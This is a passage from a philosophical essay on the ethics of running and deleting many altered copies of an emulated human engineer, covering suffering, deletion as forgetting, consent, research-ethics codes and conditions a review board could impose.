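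Researchers would catch some of these cases by monitoring the copies for the brain activity that accompanies pain in people. This would be less reliable for altered brains, which may enter states that no neuroscientist has studied. Bradley and Saad also raise the possibility of "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans cannot undergo or imagine. Nobody would know what signs to look for in those cases.

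### Whether each variant counts separately

Someone might object that the search involves only one engineer, run many times. This raises a real puzzle when the copies never diverge. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a hundred copies of a simulated world that all run the same program on the same inputs, so everyone in it has 99 exact duplicates thinking identical thoughts. It isn't obvious that a hundred identical headaches across these copies are a hundred times as bad as one.

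If identical experiences count only once, running a miserable variant four times in exactly the same way would do no more harm than running it once. But experimenters give each run different random numbers to make the tests informative, so the four copies soon have different thoughts and experiences.

Whether two copies are the same person hardly matters for suffering, but it matters much more for deletion. A variant in pain gets no relief from the existence of a contented baseline copy, even though both remember the same childhood.

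### Deletion as forgetting

Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work in a society of emulations. An emulation would make a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur would end or retire by the end of the day. Many spurs would do a single task lasting about an hour. According to Hanson, emulations would think of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and would not see its end as a death.

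The philosopher Derek Parfit supplied a basis for this attitude in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than being the same person. Relation R holds when memories, intentions and character carry over from one time to another. Chalmers explains it with a case in which surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and put them in different bodies, where both go on working well. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are not identical to each other. But Parfit held that the original has relation R to each of them, so nothing that matters has been lost.

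Parfit also described taking sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased the second half of that hour from his memory. During that half hour he was in much the same position as a spur, because nobody would later remember what he was thinking. Few people would call taking such a pill a kind of death.

Sandberg makes a similar point in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it irreversibly stops experience and identity. If an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup, it loses only its memories since the backup. This "partial death" seems less bad.

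The difficulty is that no surviving copy continues from the deleted copy's last moment. The survivors share its past but not its final hour or, in the search, its final week. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for later revival, mentions an argument that deleting branches may be permissible as long as memories persist. Older memories persist in the other copies, but those formed since the copying are lost.

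Many philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier stage. A 2009 survey asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. Anyone who thinks that a perfect duplicate doesn't preserve a person shouldn't be reassured when an imperfect one survives.

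Bradley and Saad hold that the developers create and destroy many distinct persons, and that completely deleting a copy leaves nothing of that person. They add that if death is bad because it takes away good things, deleting an emulation could be worse than a human death, because the emulation might have lived indefinitely.

Suppose Parfit was right and deleting a spur does it no harm. A typical variant differs from its nearest survivor by one change to its brain and a week of experience. The nearest survivor is usually the emulation that the round started from, so the gap doesn't widen as the search goes on. If the change strengthened one type of receptor by 5%, the variant probably differs from the survivor less than the engineer has changed in the past year. Deleting this variant would then be nearly as harmless as deleting a spur.

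Relation R comes in degrees, so deleting a variant destroys more of what matters if the variant has changed more. Suppose one variant becomes a slightly slower engineer, while another loses all interest in pumps and comes to love music. Other copies still have the music lover's childhood memories, but none of them shares what it now cares about most.

The music lover may also object to being deleted. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving by emulation would, by definition, share the enthusiasm. By the same reasoning, baseline copies of an engineer who is relaxed about deletion will be relaxed about it too. But a variant is no longer a faithful copy, and the change may have removed the engineer's relaxed attitude. The engineer would then have chosen on behalf of someone who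 disagrees, whereas Hanson's emulations choose what to forget themselves.

A week is about a two-thousandth of a forty-year life, and people forget most of an ordinary week within a year. Parfit considered a similarly short period, imagining that a faulty scanner makes a replica of him on Mars but damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live on Earth. He concluded that dying while his replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who agrees should not be much troubled by a week's divergence in itself, though a copy might fall in love or lose its religious faith during that week. Many more such changes would be lost after the year-long tests that some abilities require. Hanson thinks it unclear whether identity fades continuously as copies grow apart or changes at definite points. If it fades continuously, there is a reason to keep tests short, but no length is safe.

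Deletion may be a mercy for a copy in lasting misery. Bradley and Saad think this could be the most promising defence of destroying Emma's copies. But this defence requires admitting that the developers caused the misery, so it can't excuse the process as a whole.

### Storing instead of deleting

Experimenters could stop a failed variant and save its final state. A stopped copy feels nothing, so if nobody ever restarts it, being stored is no different for the copy from being deleted. But storage is reversible, and its value to the copy depends on how likely someone is to restart it and what its life would then be like.

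Storing 80,000 final states at 3 to 5 petabytes each would take 240 to 400 exabytes. Recording only what changed since the starting state would take less. If the computer's arithmetic is exactly repeatable, experimenters could instead keep the change they made to the copy, the random numbers and the inputs, and recreate the final state by running the week again. The copy would then live through the week a second time, which might be acceptable if the week was pleasant but not if it was full of terror.

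Since experimenters know exactly what they changed, they can also do what doctors rarely can, which is to return the receptor to its original strength and let the copy carry on with its memories of the week. This wouldn't remove what the altered brain had learned in the meantime, including any lasting fear, but it would often be a good start.

They would then have tens of thousands of extra people to look after. Hanson expects retired emulations to live cheaply by running slowly, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of human speed, 80,000 copies would need about as much arithmetic as 80 at full speed, though the computer would have to load them into memory in turn. Gizmodo's report on a talk by Sandberg mentions both indefinite storage and a possible right to live in real time, which would let an emulation interact properly with people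 outside the computer. An emulation retired at a thousandth of human speed couldn't do this.

Sandberg argued that if it would be wrong to end the life of a human patient in some condition, it is also wrong to end an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge quotes his worry that laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" who use significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing them would ease the problem, because a paused emulation needs only storage. Doctors can't pause a human patient, so we can't tell from the rules about ending human lives whether a long pause is acceptable.

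Bradley and Saad doubt that backups help much. They think backups at best reduce wrongful destruction while increasing wrongful creation, and they ask what would stop somebody from eventually destroying the backups too. Storing a file that nobody runs doesn't seem to be wrongful creation. But they are right to worry that backups may not last, since laboratories close and run out of money. Thieves could also steal a stored mind and run it. Hanson expects most emulations to fear such theft because it could lead to torture and slavery. If nobody intends to restart a variant, deleting it may be kinder than leaving it in a poorly guarded archive.

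### What a defender can reply

One reply to the claim that failed variants are wronged is that they would not have existed without the search. This raises what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl has a child instead of waiting until she is older. The child has a bad start in life, but waiting would not have given this child a better start, because the girl would have had a different child. If the child's life is worth living, it is hard to say whom her decision harmed.

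The reply works for a variant that is a slightly worse engineer and has a pleasant week, but not for one that exists only for a week of terror. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* states that it is generally unethical to create a person whose life one expects not to be worth living. It also states that we have a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will harm someone who comes into existence tomorrow.

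If a tenth of the variants are ruined, the experimenters can be practically certain that the whole search will produce many terrible weeks, even though they can expect any single variant to have a good life because they can't tell in advance which ones will be ruined. If they can see after an hour that a running copy is terrified, leaving it to finish the test is a separate decision. They can't use the non-identity problem to excuse that decision, just as parents can't justify cruelty to a child by pointing out that the child owes them its existence.

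The reply also depends on whether the experimenters alter a copy before or after starting it. If they let it run for even a minute first, they change somebody who already exists, whereas if they alter the file first, the unaltered copy never exists. The rest of the week could be almost the same either way, so it is hard to believe that the timing decides whether anyone was wronged.

A more serious problem is that the non-identity reply conflicts with the defence of deletion as forgetting. The reply works only if the variant is someone new, but deletion counts as forgetting only if the variant is still, in the way that matters, the engineer. If it is the engineer, the experimenters have inflicted a terrible week on an existing person whom they could have left alone. If it is someone new, its whole life is one terrible week, because the engineer's forty good years belong to somebody else. Parfit's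 view allows for cases in between, but in those cases whatever strengthens one defence weakens the other.

A defender can also appeal to the size of the gains. In the optimistic version of the worked search, the final emulation performs as well as the best engineer in 550 million, and people could make as many copies of it as their hardware allowed. The 150 copy-years of ruined life amount to about two human lifetimes. Someone who weighs only total benefits against total harms might well accept that harm, and many other people would allow some harm to a few to prevent a disaster for millions.

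However, large gains justify only the harm needed to achieve them. They wouldn't justify skipping the ten-minute check, which reduces the harm and saves money. The justification also weakens with each further round. In the version with shrinking gains and extra tests, the last three rounds use nearly half of all the test lives but produce about 5% of the total gain.

Bradley and Saad are sceptical of such appeals because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders in the name of a greater good. They also consider a developer who says that less scrupulous rivals will get there first. They reply that if every developer reasons this way, developers create the race they use as an excuse, and that the leading developer has a special duty not to contribute to one. Their reply doesn't show that a large enough gain could never outweigh the harm. But a variant whose whole life is bad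 suffers the harm and receives none of the gain, so it has a complaint even if the experimenters were right to go ahead.

Most of the lives in the search might be good. If nine in ten variants have pleasant weeks, there are 72,000 good weeks and 8,000 bad ones. In a simple sum, the good outweighs the bad unless a bad week is more than nine times as bad as a good week is good, and a week of terror easily could be. Caviola and Saad's respondents did not agree on whether the welfare of digital minds will be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards yes. They were asked about a scenario in which the first such minds are machine-learning systems, so their answers are of little use for judging variants of an engineer.

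Bradley and Saad object to adding lives together like this. They argue that even within one life, a benefit doesn't generally cancel a wrong. In an example they quote from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify the theft by having supported her pay rise. They think a benefit to one being can't cancel a wrong to another, just as a thief doesn't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger. They also doubt that companies would pay to make digital lives good, since many shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well.

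The claim that 72,000 pleasant weeks do nothing for a copy in terror seems right. The experimenters could still help that copy by undoing the change and giving it some good years, even if this didn't erase the wrong. Deleting it would end its misery but leave nobody to compensate.

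## Consent and the conditions for a permissible search

A copy that lives through a week of terror has grounds for complaint, unless perhaps it agreed to take the risk. People volunteer for drug trials and dangerous jobs, and we usually think their agreement changes what others may do to them. Experimenters can't ask a copy for consent before it exists, but they can ask the engineer whose brain they plan to copy, and the engineer might agree.

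### Agreeing before the copies exist

Suppose the engineer reads the plan for the search, thinks it over and signs. That evening the experimenters save the engineer's state and make every copy from it. An unaltered copy wakes up remembering the plan, the doubts and the signature, and it wants the search to succeed for the engineer's reasons. We hold people to contracts they signed the day before partly because they remember signing and still have much the same aims, and both are true of the copy.

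Hanson's picture of an emulation economy relies on agreements of this kind. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. A copy would start with certain resources, on the understanding that its life ends when it can no longer pay to live.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whether an emulation has a legal duty to fulfil a contract that it "had no part in signing". That description fits if the emulation's makers recorded the brain before the engineer signed. If they recorded it afterwards, the emulation remembers signing and has about as good a claim as the engineer to be the signatory.

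The engineer also has to understand what they are signing. In the first round of the worked search, the experimenters run 4,000 altered copies and 100 baseline copies while the engineer goes home. Of the 4,101 people who will remember signing, 4,100 will wake up in the laboratory. If a tenth of the altered copies are ruined, 400 people will have a terrible week. A careful engineer would sign only if they would accept about a one-in-ten chance of living through such a week themselves and then being deleted.

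Experimenters can check the volunteer's answer by asking again, this time putting the question to the hundred baseline copies, who are unaltered and wake up knowing that they aren't going home. This tests the volunteer's consent more directly than any drug trial can. If three of these copies refuse to continue, about 120 of the 4,000 altered copies would probably have refused even without the changes.

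In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published, Hanson argued that possible people, if they could bargain, would prefer a chance of a short life to no life at all. Shulman answered that possible future people can't be party to current deals. This objection is weak for an unaltered copy, because the person who made the deal existed and the copy continues that person, but it is stronger if a change turns the copy into someone the engineer would hardly recognise.

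### What the signature may not cover

A surgical patient takes the risk in the hope of being cured, but in the search the copy has the bad week and the engineer collects the fee. This matters less if the engineer signed to help create better engineers, because an unaltered copy shares that aim and its week serves it. If the engineer signed for the money, the copy also wants money but will never get any. Experimenters could compensate the copy instead, perhaps with a year of pleasant life after the test.

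Some people would not accept the signature as consent. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions supporters of emulation who believe that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it is a death. On that view, an engineer has no right to volunteer a copy, just as they would have no right to volunteer an identical twin.

A change to the brain may also damage a copy's ability to weigh risks or to refuse. A copy that has become more obedient will keep agreeing, which is only weak evidence that it consents, and a copy that has lost its speech can't voice an objection. An observer could mistake either for a copy that is happy to continue.

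Even a copy with sound judgement may change its mind. Some psychiatric patients sign instructions asking their doctors to treat them in a future crisis, whatever they say at the time. Such instructions are defensible because the treatment is for the patient's own good and the patient may later approve of it. If the experimenters delete the copy after seven days, it gets no benefit and has no chance to approve later.

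### A request to stop on day three

Suppose four copies of one variant are given their week of design problems, and on the third day one asks to stop, perhaps because it is frightened or bored, or thinks the test is pointless. A volunteer who leaves a drug trial can go home, but this copy lives on the laboratory's computer, and the experimenters had planned to delete it when the test ended. If asking to stop only brings the deletion forward, unhappy copies will keep quiet. The experimenters therefore have to offer an alternative, such as undoing the change and letting the copy live on, or pausing it until they can do so.

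They should also ask the other three copies how they are. If one baseline copy in a hundred asks to stop, the chance that at least two of a variant's four copies would ask by coincidence is about 1 in 1,700. Two requests are therefore strong evidence that the change is making the copies unhappy.

Letting the copy go harms the search very little. The experimenters keep the results from its first three days, so they have 24 days of work from this variant instead of 28. If luck averages out over time in the usual way, the reliability of the variant's score falls from 0.76 to 0.73.

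How they score the unfinished test matters more. If they count the missing days as zero, a variant that asks to stop will lose to one that doesn't, and twenty rounds of selection could produce emulations that never complain. They could largely avoid this problem by scoring only the days the copy worked.

The experimenters might object that the engineer agreed to seven days. They could start a baseline copy, describe the request and ask what to do. That copy would know what the engineer meant by signing, but not what the variant's third day was like.

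### Rules for research on people

American judges drew up *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Its ninth point allows subjects to end an experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. A terrified copy could use this right, but perhaps not one that was only bored. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, allows participants to withdraw at any time without penalty (Clinical Leader, 2024), so the bored copy could leave too.

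If a copy asks to leave a test, the experimenters have to stop, even if the change has damaged its judgement. The Declaration gives extra protection to people who can't consent. A legal representative has to consent for them, and researchers may include them only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. Researchers should also respect their objections. A baseline copy would be an unusually well-informed representative, but no representative can approve a test that offers the subject nothing and may be terrifying.

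The engineer's signature doesn't relieve the experimenters of responsibility either. Under the Declaration, researchers remain responsible for protecting participants who have consented.

The duty to inform volunteers applies well here. Before the first round, nobody can tell the engineer much about what the changes will feel like, but by the tenth, the experimenters have records of 9,000 variants, and a new volunteer could talk to a copy that has been through a test.

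Other rules are hard to apply to such a search. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the researchers are also subjects. A search that ruins a tenth of its variants breaks this rule, unless undoing a change counts as preventing the injury. An emulated experimenter who altered copies of themselves might claim the exception, but an experimenter who stays outside the test runs none of the risk, unlike a doctor who takes an untested vaccine along with the other subjects. The Declaration of Helsinki also requires treatment and compensation for participants harmed by research, which nobody can give to a deleted copy.

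Both codes assume that each subject is one person. If the engineer withdraws consent on day three, some of the 4,000 running copies may want to finish, and it isn't clear whose wishes should count. It seems best to let each copy decide for itself once awake, because it will live with the result.

No law or research guideline from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal with emulations of people. Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration of Helsinki would already apply, because it covers research on identifiable human data and an emulation is arguably such data. This reading might protect the engineer but harm the copy, because the engineer may be entitled to have the copy erased as their data, even if it wants to live. US federal research rules define a human subject as a living individual, so a court would have to decide whether an emulation is alive. The European Union's AI Act protects people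 from AI systems but doesn't protect the systems themselves.

Cision's *Can software suffer?* lists questions that Sandberg raised in 2014, including what legal status several emulations running in parallel would have and what happens if someone "kills" one version while others keep running. Both questions remain legally unsettled.

### Who would volunteer

Mennen expected the early volunteers to be unrepresentative. The first methods of scanning a brain will probably destroy it, which will put off cautious people. An evolutionary search will then produce many psychologically broken copies, so the emulations who run such a search on themselves will be those who aren't horrified by this. Both effects select against people who take caution and stable goals seriously, the people one would most want in charge of the search. Mennen saw a weaker effect in the other direction, because many people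 enthusiastic about uploading also worry about AI safety.

Someone replying to Mennen suggested emulating cryopreserved brains instead. These people have already died, so they don't need to be unusually willing to risk their lives. But they may have signed consent forms decades earlier, so experimenters would have to wake an unaltered copy and ask again.

Feygin and colleagues propose accepting volunteers aged 21 to 65 and excluding members of the research team and their families, who might feel pressure to take part. Finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allows, to give them time to understand the decision and back out. Because an emulation knows its original's secrets, they also suggest considering consent from close relations. Most of these measures would suit a search on copies. But the proposal also favours people who are passive and averse to conflict,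 and such people may find it hard to tell an experimenter to stop.

Shulman expected competition to favour groups of copies whose members accept deletion for a shared aim. He thought some people already hold suitable views. Those who accept Parfit's account of survival may see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Shulman added that trial-and-error training could strengthen this willingness in copies.

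Hanson replied that emulations don't need such devotion. He argued that contracts and property rights would mostly be enough, along with mild selection for people who accept these deals peacefully. In 2008 he had supported this view by noting that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive elderly people, and that most of those societies weren't totalitarian.

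Hanson also listed ways to prevent revolts when owners evict obsolete copies from their hardware. Owners could train emulations that had never revolted, even in simulations designed to provoke a revolt, or have other copies of the same mind shut the obsolete ones down. They might have to promise the copies an endless retirement at a slow running speed, but he expected cultures that could avoid such promises to have a competitive advantage. Shulman agreed that these methods could work but worried that a government could use equally strong methods to take control of the world.

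Hanson is probably right that an economy of short-lived copies could be stable without fanatics. But his historical evidence shows what people will put up with when they have no alternative, which is different from consent. The Nuremberg Code requires a free choice, without force, deceit or any hidden form of coercion.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) counts someone as extremely vulnerable to you if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from you, and you are free to withhold it. An emulation that lives on a laboratory's hardware depends on the laboratory in this way for its life. If the laboratory might switch it off for refusing, an invitation to join the search is close to a threat. An emulation with savings, its own hardware or another job can refuse, so its agreement means more.

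Chomanski would let emulations buy protection from competing agencies, or choose their citizenship, so that they never depend on a single protector. That could work for emulations with steady wages. A copy that lives for a week has no income and no time to compare agencies, so someone would have to pay for its protection before it wakes.

Selection can also undermine consent. Every clinical trial selects willing participants, and their consent still counts. But suppose the experimenters ask each round's winner whether they may alter copies of it, and turn to the runner-up if the winner refuses. In the first round, building on the runner-up would gain about 2.5 points instead of 2.9, a loss so small that the experimenters would have little reason to respect a refusal. After twenty rounds, they would have selected for willingness to consent as well as engineering ability. To prevent this, a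 refusal by the winner would have to stop the search, or at least send it back to an earlier round.

### Animals as substitutes

Experimenters could begin with emulated animals, and the third point of the Nuremberg Code requires experiments on people to build on results from animal experiments. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports that Sandberg expected the first attempts at emulation to use animals with well-mapped nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and later ones to use mice. Live Science notes that some people hope virtual laboratory animals will replace real ones. But in a talk covered by Gizmodo, Sandberg pointed out that developing accurate emulations will probably take many experiments on real animals first.

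Emulated animals might suffer too, which is why Sandberg's rule covers them. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) describes another talk, in which Sandberg suggested that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Existing law may not protect emulated animals. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice most often used in research, and that lawmakers could exclude emulated animals too.

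Another danger is that the search would work too well. In *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), Peter McCluskey considered a scenario in which an emulated bonobo reaches human ability within one to ten years, and one of the routes he listed is this kind of search. He gave at least a 20% chance that such an emulation would keep improving at least as fast as a human emulation made later. He cited the bonobo's general-purpose mind and near-human language ability as evidence for this. The main evidence against it was that brain size seems to matter somewhat for intelligence, and usefully adding neurons to an existing mind may be hard.

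McCluskey didn't expect medical researchers to have much reason to make bonobos cleverer. He was more concerned about armies, game companies and financial firms. He also thought ethical and legal barriers to emulating humans could mean that only animal emulations existed for a long time. A review board that demanded years of work on apes before any work on people would add to this danger. McCluskey thought other species posed much less risk, so a board could ask for tests on mice and forbid a search on apes.

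If an emulated bonobo became much better at language, it might come to understand what the experimenters were doing and ask them to stop. It would then have a strong claim to the protections given to human research subjects, but nobody would have consented to the experiments on its behalf.

### What a review board could require

A board could require consent from the engineer and each round's winner, and still attach conditions to the search. The figures below are for the search in the worked example, in which each round takes 4,000 copy-weeks.

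1. Try each change on part of a brain before a whole one. Testing 1,000 changes for a week each, on a piece with 1% of the brain's synapses, takes about as much computation as ten copy-weeks. The search will miss some changes that help only in a whole brain. Nobody knows how large a piece must be before it can suffer, so the pieces should be small.

2. Keep changes small and easy to undo. In Fisher's model, halving the size of each change cuts the average harm from 2 points to 0.5, and nearly a third of variants are then better than the baseline copy, instead of a sixth. But the gain from the first round falls from 2.9 points to 1.1, so the search would need more than twice as many rounds to get as far.

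3. Begin with short runs of one copy of each variant. Extending the ten-minute check to an hour would take about six copy-weeks a round. Damage may take days to appear, so the board could make the experimenters wait until the first copy has finished its week before they start the other three. Each round then takes two weeks instead of one, but a change whose harm appears late ruins one copy's week instead of four.

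4. Monitor every copy for distress. Someone other than the experimenters could talk to each copy for half an hour a day. An unaltered copy of the engineer would be a good interviewer, because it should quickly notice if the variant isn't itself. The interviews would add about 2% to the computation and take 6% of an eight-hour working day. Baseline copies would need them too, to keep the comparison fair. If the monitors wrongly stopped 5% of the healthy copies, the search would also lose about 5% of its tests.

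5. Set a stopping rule before the search begins. Any copy could leave on request, and the experimenters would drop a variant if two of its four copies asked to leave. They would halt the whole search if more than, say, 2% of the copies in a round were in serious distress. If a tenth of the variants were ruined, this limit would end the search in its first round, and the experimenters would have to find safer changes before trying again.

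6. Restore or store copies instead of deleting them. Giving a good year to every copy of a ruined variant would take 8,000 copy-years, more than five times as much as the search itself. If the short first runs reduced the number of harmed copies to 2,000, their good years would still take more computation than the search. Storing the other copies is cheaper, but the laboratory would have to set aside money for the archive in case it closed.

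7. Have outsiders review every round. At five times human speed, twenty rounds of week-long tests take about a month. If a human board needed a month to review each round, the search would take nearly two years. Emulated reviewers could work faster, but someone would have to vet them first. Chomanski found little solid evidence that existing review boards protect research subjects, and suggested letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages. The same rule could protect copies too badly damaged to complain. The laboratory would have to open its records to people looking for a case against it, and, as Chomanski recognised, those people would profit if they found abuse.
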